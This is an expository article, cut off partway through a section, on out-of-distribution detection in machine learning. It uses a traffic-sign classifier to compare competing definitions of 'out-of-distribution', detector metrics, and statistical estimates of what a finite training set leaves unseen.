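# Out-of-distribution detection in an open world: what counts as out-of-distribution, and why training data never covers every operating condition

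## Closed-world training and open-world deployment

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that don't come from the same probability distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). A model learns from a finite set of examples, but people then use it in a world that can present things the set never contained. A detector flags unfamiliar inputs so that the system around it can abstain, warn someone or fall back on a simpler behaviour. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the term to 2017 in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but the problem is much older and has had several other names.

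### A traffic-sign classifier

The running example here is a program that reads traffic signs, trained on images of European roads. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark is a real dataset of such images. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) built it from about ten hours of video, which they recorded from a car in Germany, by day, in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. They discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images, then every class with fewer than nine signs left, and kept 30 images of each remaining sign. This left 51,840 images in 43 classes.

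A classifier for this benchmark has 43 possible answers. The team also filmed 27 other classes of German signs that are not among those answers, and a car on the same roads would pass them again. On the benchmark's test images, convolutional neural networks (layered networks that learn visual features from examples) did better than the human volunteers.

### What test accuracy measures

The usual theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from a single distribution $P(x,y)$, where $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label. The shorthand is i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. If the classifier is $f$, the share of test images it gets right then estimates $a = P(f(x)=y)$, its accuracy on everything $P$ can produce, and one can work out how good the estimate is. The German test set has 12,630 images. For a true accuracy of 99%, and with fully independent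 images, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.01 / 12630} \approx 0.0009,$$

or about 0.09 percentage points. The images are not fully independent, since they come 30 to a sign. In the worst case only the 421 signs count as separate draws, and the error rises to about half a point. That is still a decent measurement. (Stallkamp and colleagues also kept all the images of any one sign in the same subset, because otherwise the test set would have contained near-copies of training images.)

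But it measures performance only on $P$, which here means images taken in Germany in daytime, during three months of 2010, with one model of camera. Two classifiers that agree on every image $P$ can produce will get identical scores on any test set from $P$, even if they disagree on images taken at night. One could be right about every night image and the other wrong about all of them, and more test data from $P$ would not show which is which.

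The same point in numbers: suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images in use comes from elsewhere, and the classifier's accuracy on those is $b$. Its accuracy in use is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b.$$

The test set estimates $a$ but not $b$. With $a = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, accuracy in use can be anywhere between 94.05% and 99.05%. If the extra images show signs outside the 43 classes, $b$ is zero because every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

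That last case follows from how such classifiers work. The network computes one number $z_k$ for each of its $K$ classes. A function named softmax usually turns these into positive values that add up to one,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

and the answer is the class with the largest $p_k$. Some class always has the largest value. An Australian kangaroo warning is a yellow diamond, and so is the German sign for a priority road; a classifier that knows the second and not the first may well report a priority road, possibly with a high $p_k$, since the $p_k$ only compare the known classes with one another.

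*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) makes a geometric version of this argument about support vector machines, an older type of classifier that separates classes with a plane. Each side of the plane extends forever, so the classifier labels a raccoon that falls on the "dog" side as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data. Adding a 44th output for "something else" to fix this would require training examples of something else, and Scheirer and colleagues doubt that anyone can gather a fair sample of those.

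### Where "closed world" and "open world" come from

The terms "closed world" and "open world" come from database research. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, asked what a program should conclude when it cannot prove a statement from its database. Under the closed-world assumption, it concludes that the statement is false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the program concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities. Under the open-world assumption, the program treats a statement it can neither prove nor disprove as unknown.

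His second example shows how much the two can differ. There are four teachers, a, b, c and d, and the database records that a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If the query is who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is c and d, but the open-world answer is an empty list because the database records no one as not teaching B.

Reiter acknowledged that the closed-world reading "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", but he thought this was acceptable for most applications. The reading can also lead to contradictions. Suppose a database records that a or b has some property, but not which. A program can't prove that either one has it, so under the closed-world rule neither does, which contradicts the database.

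An airline can have total knowledge of its flights because it writes the timetable. Nobody writes the timetable for what passes in front of a car's camera, and this is roughly where machine learning took up the words. Scheirer and colleagues observed that nearly all experiments in computer vision were "closed set": the researchers knew every test class at training time. In open-set recognition, by contrast, unknown classes turn up in testing, and the classifier must be able to reject an input as well as name it. They proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

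$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

The target classes are those the system has to identify. With 43 training classes, 43 targets and 43 test classes, openness is zero. Returning the 27 discarded German classes to the test raises it to about 13%, and 500 test classes would raise it to about 60%. The formula is useful for describing a benchmark but less useful on the road, where nobody knows the number of test classes. Scheirer and colleagues expected openness to approach 100% for almost any unconstrained problem.

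Their other idea has lasted better. They call the region far from all known training data "open space", and define the open space risk of a recognition function $f$ as

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx},$$

where $f(x)=1$ if the system accepts $x$ as, say, a stop sign and 0 if it does not, $O$ is open space, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples. In words: of all the territory the system claims for stop signs, how much is nowhere near a stop sign it has seen? Training then looks for an $f$ that makes $R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$ small. $R_E$ is the error on the training data, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much that error matters.

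Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, defined an open-world system as one whose set of known classes grows over time. The system rejects unknown inputs, people label them, and the system adds the new classes without retraining from scratch. Bendale and Boult also proved that if a score is a sum of functions that decrease with distance from the known data, some threshold on it reduces open space risk to any chosen level, including zero. They note that the theorem does not cover many common scores, because these do not decrease steadily with distance, and that at the zero-risk threshold the system may recognise almost nothing beyond its training examples.

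In both logic and machine learning, the closed-world assumption treats the record as complete, but the two fields differ in what they leave open. Reiter's open-world database has a fixed set of individuals, four teachers and three students, and leaves open which statements about them are true. In machine learning, the open-world assumption allows that inputs may include kinds that were absent from training and that nobody can list in advance. The closed-world assumption in machine learning is that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data, with the same classes. Unlike Reiter's, this is also a claim about probability.

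The closed-world assumption is sometimes harmless. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, cites face recognition at border control, where the closed setting has been good enough because every input can be assumed to be a face. The assumption fails when a medical system encounters a disease that was not in its training data.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

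The joint distribution factors as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ describes how often each image occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ describes what the correct label is for a given image. The two standard kinds of shift correspond to different problems.

In covariate shift the inputs change and the labelling rule stays put:

$$p_{\text{use}}(x) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{use}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x).$$

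For example, the traffic-sign classifier receives different pixels at night, but a stop sign is still a stop sign. The second equation is a statement about the world, and the training data cannot confirm it for images outside the training set.

In semantic shift, inputs arrive whose correct label is not among the known ones. If $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}} = \{1, \dots, K\}$ is the set of classes in training, then

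$$p_{\text{use}}(y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}}) > 0.$$

The kangaroo sign belongs here, and so do the 27 classes that the benchmark dropped.

The distinction between covariate shift and semantic shift matters because the classifier should respond differently to each. It should still answer correctly at night, but it should decline to classify a kangaroo sign because none of its labels is correct. Yang and colleagues report that most work on OOD detection therefore targets semantic shift and leaves covariate shift to research on robustness, though not everyone accepts that division. The type of shift also cannot be identified from the images alone, because new classes change $p(x)$ too.

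Crossing a border tends to bring some of each. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) studies a mild case. The two countries draw their pictograms slightly differently, but a driver who knows only the Austrian ones understands the German ones at first sight. The paper's experiments, which use synthetic images of both sets, are partly meant to find out whether a neural network can do the same. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests models across regions in a large benchmark. To test a model on one region, it removes from the training data both that region's dataset and the region's images in all the other sources. This is a much harsher test than a random split, and closer to what a carmaker faces when it enters a new market.

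Researchers also describe OOD inputs as near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly differ from it. For a classifier trained on speed limit signs of 80 and 100 but not 90, a 90 sign is near-OOD because it has the same red ring and nearly the same digits, while a photograph of a meal is far-OOD. There is no agreed boundary between the two, but the ordering is useful because the 90 sign is much harder to detect as OOD than the meal, and it is the input a car will encounter.

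### Neighbouring tasks

Several older fields address similar problems under other names. Yang and colleagues distinguish them by four questions: which shift the task looks for, whether the familiar inputs form one class or several, whether the system must also sort those inputs into their classes, and whether there is a training phase.

| Task | What it looks for | Must also classify the familiar inputs? | With traffic signs |
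|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Departures from a predefined "normal", through either shift | No | Spotting misprinted stop signs in a sign factory |
| Novelty detection | Inputs of no training class, often to learn from later | No | Collecting sign types outside the 43 |
| Outlier detection | Items unlike the majority of a given collection, through either shift | No; there is no separate training phase | Cleaning stray images out of the ten hours of video |
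| Open-set recognition | Inputs of no training class | Yes | Naming the 43 classes and rejecting other signs |
| OOD detection | Mostly inputs of no training class; in some work covariate shift too | Usually | The same, plus rejecting things that are not signs |

The last two rows describe nearly the same task, but the tests differ. For open-set recognition, researchers usually split one dataset by class and hold out some of the classes, whereas for OOD detection they usually treat one dataset as ID and others as OOD.

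### How a detector works

Nearly every detector follows the same steps. It first computes a score $s(x)$ for the input, where a higher score means the input is more familiar. The score might be based on the largest softmax value, the distance to the training data, or an estimate of how probable the input is. The detector then compares the score with a threshold $\tau$. If $s(x) \geq \tau$, it accepts the input as ID and passes on the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it declares the input OOD, and the system has to respond. The car might ignore the camera and use the speed limit from its map, alert the driver, or save the image for a person to label.

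Engineers normally set $\tau$ using held-out ID data, since that is the data they have. Choosing $\tau$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs sets the false alarm rate at 5%, as long as ID inputs in deployment still resemble the held-out data. This does not guarantee any limit on how many OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts.

Two measures of that are standard, and ten invented scores are enough to compute both.

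- Five images of known signs (ID): 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.62
- Five images of other things (OOD): 0.89, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.21

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The OOD score 0.89 is below three of the ID scores, 0.70 is below four, and each of the remaining three is below all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 22 pairs in the right order, so AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. (A tie counts as half a pair.)

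FPR@95 (the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance) is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Accepting four of the five ID images gives only 80%, so the threshold has to be 0.62 to accept all five. Two of the five OOD images, at 0.89 and 0.70, score above that, so FPR@95 is 40%.

AUROC can look respectable even when FPR@95 is poor. Suppose the lowest ID score were 0.20 instead of 0.62, as if a branch had half hidden one of the signs. Three more ID-OOD pairs would be ranked wrongly, and AUROC would fall to 19/25 = 0.76. The threshold would have to drop to 0.20, so every OOD image would pass and FPR@95 would be 100%.

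Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, although this strongly affects how many of a deployed detector's alarms are real. Suppose a detector has an FPR@95 of 40% and one image in a thousand is OOD. Among 100,000 images, 100 are OOD, and the detector catches 60 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 99,900 ordinary images, which produces 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 84 is real. The 40% was also measured on OOD images chosen beforehand, so it may not hold for the others a car will meet.

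## What counts as out-of-distribution: the competing definitions

Measuring a detector's error rates requires deciding beforehand which test images are OOD, and researchers disagree on how to decide. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* notes that the definition often stays implicit and varies with the application. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work, including the founding papers, and wrote their own for *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that runs nearly 40 detection methods under the same rules.

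At least five definitions are in use. An input may count as OOD because it comes from a different distribution, because its correct label is new, because inputs like it were improbable in training, because the model gets it wrong, or because it lies outside the conditions that engineers specified for the system. A photograph of a meal is OOD for a traffic-sign classifier under all five, but the definitions disagree on harder cases.

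### Data from a different distribution

Taken literally, data are OOD if they come from a distribution other than the training one. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) writes this as $p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. This definition is useful because any departure from the training distribution is a reason to stop relying on test accuracy, and because it also works where there are no classes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper adds that the OOD label does not identify what changed, which could be the starting conditions, what the program observes, how its surroundings respond to its actions, or the rewards.

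Defining OOD as a difference between distributions is hard to apply to single inputs, because a dataset can be OOD even when no individual input is unusual. *A System-Level View* gives the example of a pedestrian detector deployed in a new country with more pedestrians. This is label shift, in which $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. There are more pedestrians, but they look the same as before.

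Suppose stop signs appear in 2% of the training images and 4% of the images from a new country, and the two sources don't differ in any other way. If half the incoming images come from each source, the probability that an image with a stop sign comes from the new country is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.02), or two thirds, which is weak grounds for calling it OOD. A thousand images from one source would usually be enough to identify that source, because about 20 would show stop signs if they came from the training source and about 40 if they came from the new country, with a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 6.

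More generally, let $P$ be the training distribution, with density $p$, and let a share $\pi$ of the inputs come from another distribution $Q$, with density $q$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{from } Q \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}.$$

This probability equals one only where $p(x) = 0$ and $q(x) > 0$, that is, outside the support of $P$ (the region where $P$ places probability). Where the two supports overlap, either distribution could have produced the input. Determining which is more likely requires $q$ and $\pi$, which a deployed detector doesn't have.

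It isn't clear that a single photograph comes from only one distribution. A picture of a sign in fog belongs both to the images from one November morning and to the images from a whole year of driving. The morning's images differ from the training data, but the year's may not. Nothing in the picture gives a reason to choose one grouping over the other.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats the task as a hypothesis test on a single observation, $x$. The null hypothesis is that $x$ comes from $P$, and the alternative is that it comes from some $Q$ in a family $\mathcal{Q}$. The choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ is important. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that no method is guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about which alternatives matter.

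Farquhar and Gal object to the difference-in-distribution definition in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* (2022). They think its ambiguity is risky because people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They instead distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. With traffic signs, a transformed distribution could be the German test images with artificial blur, and a related one could be images from Austrian roads. Animals and buildings, which lie outside anything the training distribution covers, could form a complement distribution, and computer-generated patterns could form a synthetic one. A detector that rejects every computer-generated pattern may still fail on the Austrian images. Farquhar and Gal offer researchers a template for stating which shifts their work considers, which seems more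 useful than arguing over the definition of OOD.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues take a stricter line. On their definition, $Q$ is OOD with respect to $P$ if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some region $D$ satisfies

$$Q(D) > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P(D) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

Since a probability smaller than every positive number is zero, the definition requires a region $D$ that contains all of $Q$'s probability and none of $P$'s. The country with more stop signs no longer qualifies as out-of-distribution. But $D$ is a region of image-label pairs $(x, y)$, while a detector receives only $x$. If snow covers so much of a sign that it could belong to a known or unknown class, its true label may separate it from the training data even though its image does not.

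### A new class

For image classification, Zhang and colleagues use a simpler rule, under which an image with true label $y$ is OOD if $y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$, where $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$ is the set of labels the classifier knows. Only semantic shift counts under this rule, and Yang and colleagues prefer the same reading for most tasks.

This gives a verdict on a single image without a threshold, and the classifier loses nothing by declining to answer. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) defend this focus by arguing that the cases of practical interest are those that differ in meaning for a specified context, such as object recognition, and not simply those that come from another dataset.

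Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because a classifier should still label it a dog. Under their formal definition, however, a distribution of blurry dogs is OOD if the training distribution places no probability on blurry images, because the two distributions do not overlap. Their benchmark follows the label rule rather than the formal definition.

They also adapt open space risk, the measure by which Scheirer and colleagues asked how much of the territory a system claims lies far from its training examples. The new version replaces territory with probability:

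$$R_O(f) = \frac{\iint f(x)\, p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy}{\iint f(x)\, p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy + \iint f(x)\, p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy}.$$

A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs has a risk of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or about 0.30. If ID and OOD inputs arrive in equal numbers, about 30% of the inputs it accepts are OOD.

Scheirer and colleagues' version needs only the training examples and a notion of distance, whereas the adapted version needs someone to supply a distribution of OOD inputs. A detector can also minimise risk without being useful. For example, one that accepts a single very typical stop sign and rejects everything else has zero risk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance on the classifier's own task has to count too, and that in practice people report AUROC and similar measures rather than risk.

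The main difficulty with the new-class definition is that it depends on the list of labels. For the classifier trained only on 80 and 100 signs, a 90 sign is a new class if the task is to read the number, but it is ID if the task is only to tell speed limits from other signs. People also have to apply the list to actual pictures. To build OOD sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one source and 1,305 from another because their content overlapped with those ten classes.

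### Low density under the training distribution

A definition can also set the labels aside and ask how probable the input itself was in training. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, define the OOD region as a lower level set of the training density:

$$\mathcal{L} = \{\, x : p_{\text{in}}(x) \leq \beta \,\}, \qquad \text{with } \beta \text{ chosen so that } \int_{\mathcal{L}} p_{\text{in}}(x)\,dx = 0.05.$$

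The OOD region consists of the lowest-density inputs that together hold 5% of the probability. If inputs were single numbers from a standard normal distribution, the density threshold $\beta$ would be about 0.058, and the OOD region would be everything at least 1.96 from the mean.

The rule is attractive because it applies to every input and requires no knowledge of what the OOD inputs will be. It can also be used to train a detector without OOD examples. Tao and colleagues do this with features, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before it gives its answer. They find the training images whose features lie farthest from their neighbours, add random noise to those features, keep the most remote results as artificial outliers, and train the network to separate them from the real data. With a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection as ID, the average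 FPR@95 on four other image collections was 5.76%, compared with 41.87% for a baseline that used the largest softmax value.

But this definition makes 5% of the training distribution OOD. Out of 100,000 images from the same roads, cameras and months as the training data, about 5,000 would count as OOD, although none of them is OOD in the literal sense. The 5% is also a convention. Tao and colleagues say that another rate may suit another application, and changing the rate moves the boundary.

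An input can have low density without belonging to a new class. A sign half hidden behind a branch, for example, may have low density and a familiar label. Tao and colleagues introduce OOD samples as samples from unknown classes but, a sentence later, classify an input as OOD if and only if its density is low. The density must also be estimated, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath discuss how deep generative models have assigned higher densities to OOD images than to images from the training data.

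### Inputs the model gets wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, think that all of this aims at the wrong target. They study runtime monitors, components that check a network's predictions while it operates and discard the unsafe ones. What a monitor ought to catch, they argue, is errors. If $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$, the scope of a model $f$ is the set of inputs on which it is right:

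$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{\, x : f(x) = \Omega(x) \,\}.$$

Any input outside the model's scope, $\mathcal{D}_f$, is out-of-model-scope (OMS). A perfect monitor accepts every input in $\mathcal{D}_f$ and rejects all others. Because the scope is specific to a model, retraining the network can change whether the same image is OMS.

They describe OOD detection as a stand-in for this task and say it rests on the belief that a network's knowledge covers exactly what its training data contain. Their first objection is that nobody can say where the ID region ends. They brighten the CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors and run a ResNet-34, a common type of image network, on each version. Accuracy falls from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804 at a brightness factor of 2, 0.552 at 3 and 0.379 at 4. It is unclear whether the version at factor 2 is OOD, because the images have changed but the network still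 gets four out of five right. At factor 4, some images are so washed out that "dog" may no longer be the correct label, so the new-class definition does not entirely avoid the problem either. They add that test images do not usually lie between training images in any simple geometric sense, so only the training images themselves are indisputably ID.

One could define a set of images as OOD when a model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. Guérin and colleagues find this definition unambiguous, but it classifies sets rather than single images, and it depends on the model. It could help detect a decline in performance over time, but that is a different task from identifying individual OOD images.

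Their other complaint would stand even if everyone agreed on the boundary. A model may be right about an OOD input, and a good OOD detector will then discard a valid answer, which makes the system less available. It may also be wrong about an ID input, and the detector will let the error through, which makes the system less safe. The brightness figures show how large both effects can be. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of original and brightened images, and a perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened ones and nothing else. Simple arithmetic on the accuracies then gives:

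| Brightness factor | Model's accuracy on these images | Share of rejected images the model had wrong | Share of all the model's errors that the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 19.6% | 75.7% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 44.8% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 90.8% |

At factor 2, a perfect OOD detector misses about a quarter of the errors, and four in five of the answers it rejects are correct.

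Guérin and colleagues ran a much broader version of this test. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as ID data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained the ID test images with changed brightness, added blur or coarser pixels, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. Testing these 27 pairings on two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

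They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known ID and OOD labels, and measured its recall (the share of the model's errors it rejected) and precision (the share of its rejections that were errors). On new classes, precision was always 1, because the model cannot correctly label a class it was not trained on. Median recall across those 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them even a perfect OOD detector accepted more than 7% of the model's errors. Both recall and precision were lower on the altered and adversarial images.

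The recall figures depend on the proportion of OOD images in the test, though. The ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.937, so if the test has equal numbers of familiar and new-class images, a perfect OOD detector catches 1/(1 + 0.063), or 94%, of the errors. If only one image in a hundred belongs to a new class, it catches about 14%, because most errors are then on familiar images. Guérin and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for systems that encounter new classes only occasionally.

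They then compared six real monitors over the 54 scenarios. Two use the network's features. One measures Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how the features spread and vary together, and the other, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training examples. The other four use the network's output scores: the largest softmax value, an "energy" score that combines all the outputs, and each of these with ReAct, which clips unusually large features. In pairwise statistical tests, the monitors ranked differently depending on whether the task was to find OOD images or errors. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD images. So a team that picks its monitor from an OOD leaderboard may pick the wrong one for catching errors.

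The change of target also affects how to build a monitor. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and the usual practice is to include these among the monitor's examples of normal inputs. When Guérin and colleagues left out such images, mean recall for Outside-the-Box rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68, although the statistical test detected a slight loss.

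*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) supports the distinction with radar images. The researchers trained classifiers on synthetic radar images and tested them on data that included real radar images, real radar images from a different viewing geometry, ordinary pictures and random noise. The classifiers' performance did not correlate well with an OOD algorithm's measure of how far the data were from normal.

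*A System-Level View* similarly distinguishes, in robotics, between distributional shift, which describes whole populations, and a model's "domain of competence", which concerns single predictions. Even if the distribution has not changed, a model can fail on a rare input that its finite training set represented poorly.

### Outside the specified domain

Engineers who have to argue that a vehicle is safe start by writing down its operational design domain (ODD), the set of operating conditions for which they specify the system and claim that it is safe. The ODD may include limits on rain or wind speed as well as types of road. They treat an input as OOD if it comes from outside the ODD. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), the safety guarantees may not hold there.

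Hodge and colleagues draw this as a set of regions. $W$ is everything the system could possibly encounter in the world, and $C$, a part of $W$, is the ODD. $M$ is the region the model has learned, which only approximates $C$. Inside $M$ there are gaps, labelled $B$, where the model fails because of its structure or the way it trained. They illustrate the regions with a traffic-sign detector for the European market:

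- A Chinese sign lies in $W$ but outside $C$.
- A rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies in $C$ but may lie outside $M$. The cause is a shortage of data.
- A sign that the model failed to learn because of the training settings lies in $B$. The data were there, and the fault is in the learning.

They call the Chinese sign OOD with respect to the ODD, and the other two OOD with respect to the model but inside the ODD. So their scheme includes part of what Guérin and colleagues want, but separates it from the question of where the system may operate.

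The advantage of the ODD is that people can define it before deployment, without looking at a model or its training data, and it stays the same when the model changes. It also assigns responsibility, because the developer has promised that the car will cope only inside the ODD.

The difficulty is recognising the boundary from inside the car. An ODD may specify a maximum fog density, but the camera records pixels, not fog density, and Hodge and colleagues say that it is not simple to know when a system has left its ODD in a complex environment. People also take systems outside their domains on purpose, as when someone imports a car designed for American roads into Britain. The definition also doesn't help with a vehicle that its makers claim can drive anywhere. In that case $C = W$, so nothing lies outside the domain and every failure happens inside it.

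### Four signs under five definitions

The definitions are easiest to compare on particular images. Suppose a European carmaker has a traffic-sign classifier. Its training images include very little fog and only a few examples of one rare sign, though that sign is among its classes. The ODD covers European roads, including moderate fog. The classifier now receives four images:

- a common sign in moderate fog, which it reads correctly
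- the rare European sign in clear weather, which it also reads correctly
- a Chinese sign whose meaning matches none of its classes
- a common sign in clear weather, which it misreads

| Definition | Common sign in fog | Rare European sign | Chinese sign | Common sign, misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different distribution | No verdict on one image; a foggy week's images are OOD | ID if it is as rare in use as in training | OOD | ID if conditions match training |
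| New class | ID | ID | OOD | ID |
| Low density | OOD, if among the least dense 5% | OOD, if among the least dense 5% | OOD | ID |
| Model error (OMS) | In scope | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Outside the ODD | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |

The Chinese sign is the only case classified the same way under every definition, but the appropriate response still depends on the definition. If the problem is a new class, the car need only ignore the sign or save its image for someone to label. If the car has left its ODD, the road markings and the habits of other drivers may be unfamiliar too, so the car should hand over to the driver or stop safely, even if it can read the next sign.

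The foggy sign causes the most disagreement. A low-density detector rejects it, but the classifier should answer under both the new-class definition and the OMS definition, in the latter case because its answer is right. The ODD includes fog, so the car has to work in it. A detector that rejects every foggy sign does not make the car safe in fog, and it causes a loss of service that the specification does not allow. The remedy is to collect images in fog to fill the gap in the data.

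Handling the rare sign also requires more data, but whether it counts as OOD depends heavily on how the dataset's makers treated rare classes. The German benchmark dropped classes with too few signs. A classifier trained on it could not name a sign from a dropped class, so under the new-class definition the sign would change from ID to OOD even though the sign and the road stayed the same.

The misread sign is the case most likely to hurt somebody. It is common, it appears in good conditions, and its label is on the list. Only the OMS definition flags it, and on Hodge and colleagues' map it lies in $B$. A detector that measures unfamiliarity would miss it because the sign is familiar. Retraining might fix the problem, and so might a second source of information, such as the speed limit on the car's navigation map. Hodge and colleagues also suggest a separate algorithm around the model, designed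 to look for ID inputs that produce wrong answers.

### Can errors replace unfamiliarity?

If the misread sign matters most, that favours the proposal by Guérin and colleagues to replace OOD with OMS. They argue that the change is easy because researchers have labelled datasets and can compute which predictions are wrong. This is true of a benchmark, but a car on the road doesn't have the correct answer, $\Omega(x)$, and would not need the classifier if it did. Researchers can count errors only where labels exist, and people have mostly labelled the kinds of input they already thought of collecting. A measure of unfamiliarity needs no label for the new input, which is a large part of its appeal.

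A perfect OMS monitor would raise an alarm exactly when the classifier was wrong. With two classes, building one is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier, because reversing the classifier's answer at every alarm would make it always right. Guérin and colleagues present OMS as a way to grade monitors, and most of the monitors they grade were built by others for OOD detection.

A model can also be right by luck. At a brightness factor of 3, the ResNet-34 classified 55.2% of the images correctly. Under the OMS definition, each of those correct answers is in scope, and a monitor that rejects one has made a mistake. But if the only information available to a car is that its camera is producing images like these, there is good reason for it to slow down, because nearly half of the model's answers are wrong and there is no way to tell which. An unfamiliar input may deserve caution even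 when the answer turns out to be right, but a grading scheme based only on whether each answer was right counts that caution as an error.

Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including OOD samples in OMS tests, and remark that researchers rarely do so. This seems sensible and would give a much better picture of a monitor than either kind of test alone. However, choosing which OOD samples to include still requires one of the other definitions.

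## Statistical theory: how much a finite training set leaves unseen

Collecting more images would help with both the foggy sign and the rare sign. Statisticians can estimate how much a collection of a given size still misses, but only among conditions that the collection process could produce.

### Two gaps

A sampling gap consists of conditions that the data collection could have captured but happened to miss, such as a rare sign on a side road that the car filming the German benchmark could have passed in the autumn of 2010. A structural gap consists of conditions that the collection could not have captured, including new objects, changed rules, and places or times outside the collection plan. The car could not have recorded a sign at night, because the team filmed only by day, nor a sign introduced in 2015, nor a road in Portugal. Filming ten times as much under the same plan would shrink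 the sampling gap but not the structural gap.

To write this down, sort conditions into kinds and number them $i = 1, 2, \dots$ Let $p_i$ be the probability that one draw from the collection process is of kind $i$, and $q_i$ the probability of meeting kind $i$ in use. All of $n$ independent draws miss kind $i$ with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. If $U_n$ is the probability that the next condition in use is of a kind absent from the training data, then

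$$E[U_n] = \sum_i q_i (1-p_i)^n = \sum_{i:\,p_i = 0} q_i \;+ \sum_{i:\,p_i > 0} q_i (1-p_i)^n.$$

The first sum on the right is the structural gap. It does not contain $n$, so no amount of data from the same process reduces it. The second sum is the sampling gap, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

The training sample provides information only about the sampling gap. *NOVA* (2026), which concerns AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, likewise notes that the standard estimator of unseen probability applies only to further samples from the current generating process. A collection of daytime images, for example, can't show whether or how often a car will be driven at night.

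### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

Suppose for now that use matches collection, so that $q_i = p_i$ and there is no structural gap. The total probability of the kinds that the sample did not contain is its missing mass, $M_n$, with expected value

$$E[M_n] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n.$$

If 10,000 rare road conditions each have a probability of 1 in 100,000 per drive, together they account for 10% of driving. After 100,000 drives, each condition remains unseen with probability $(1-10^{-5})^{100000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, so about 3,700 are missing from the data. The chance that the next drive includes one of these unseen conditions is about 3.7%.

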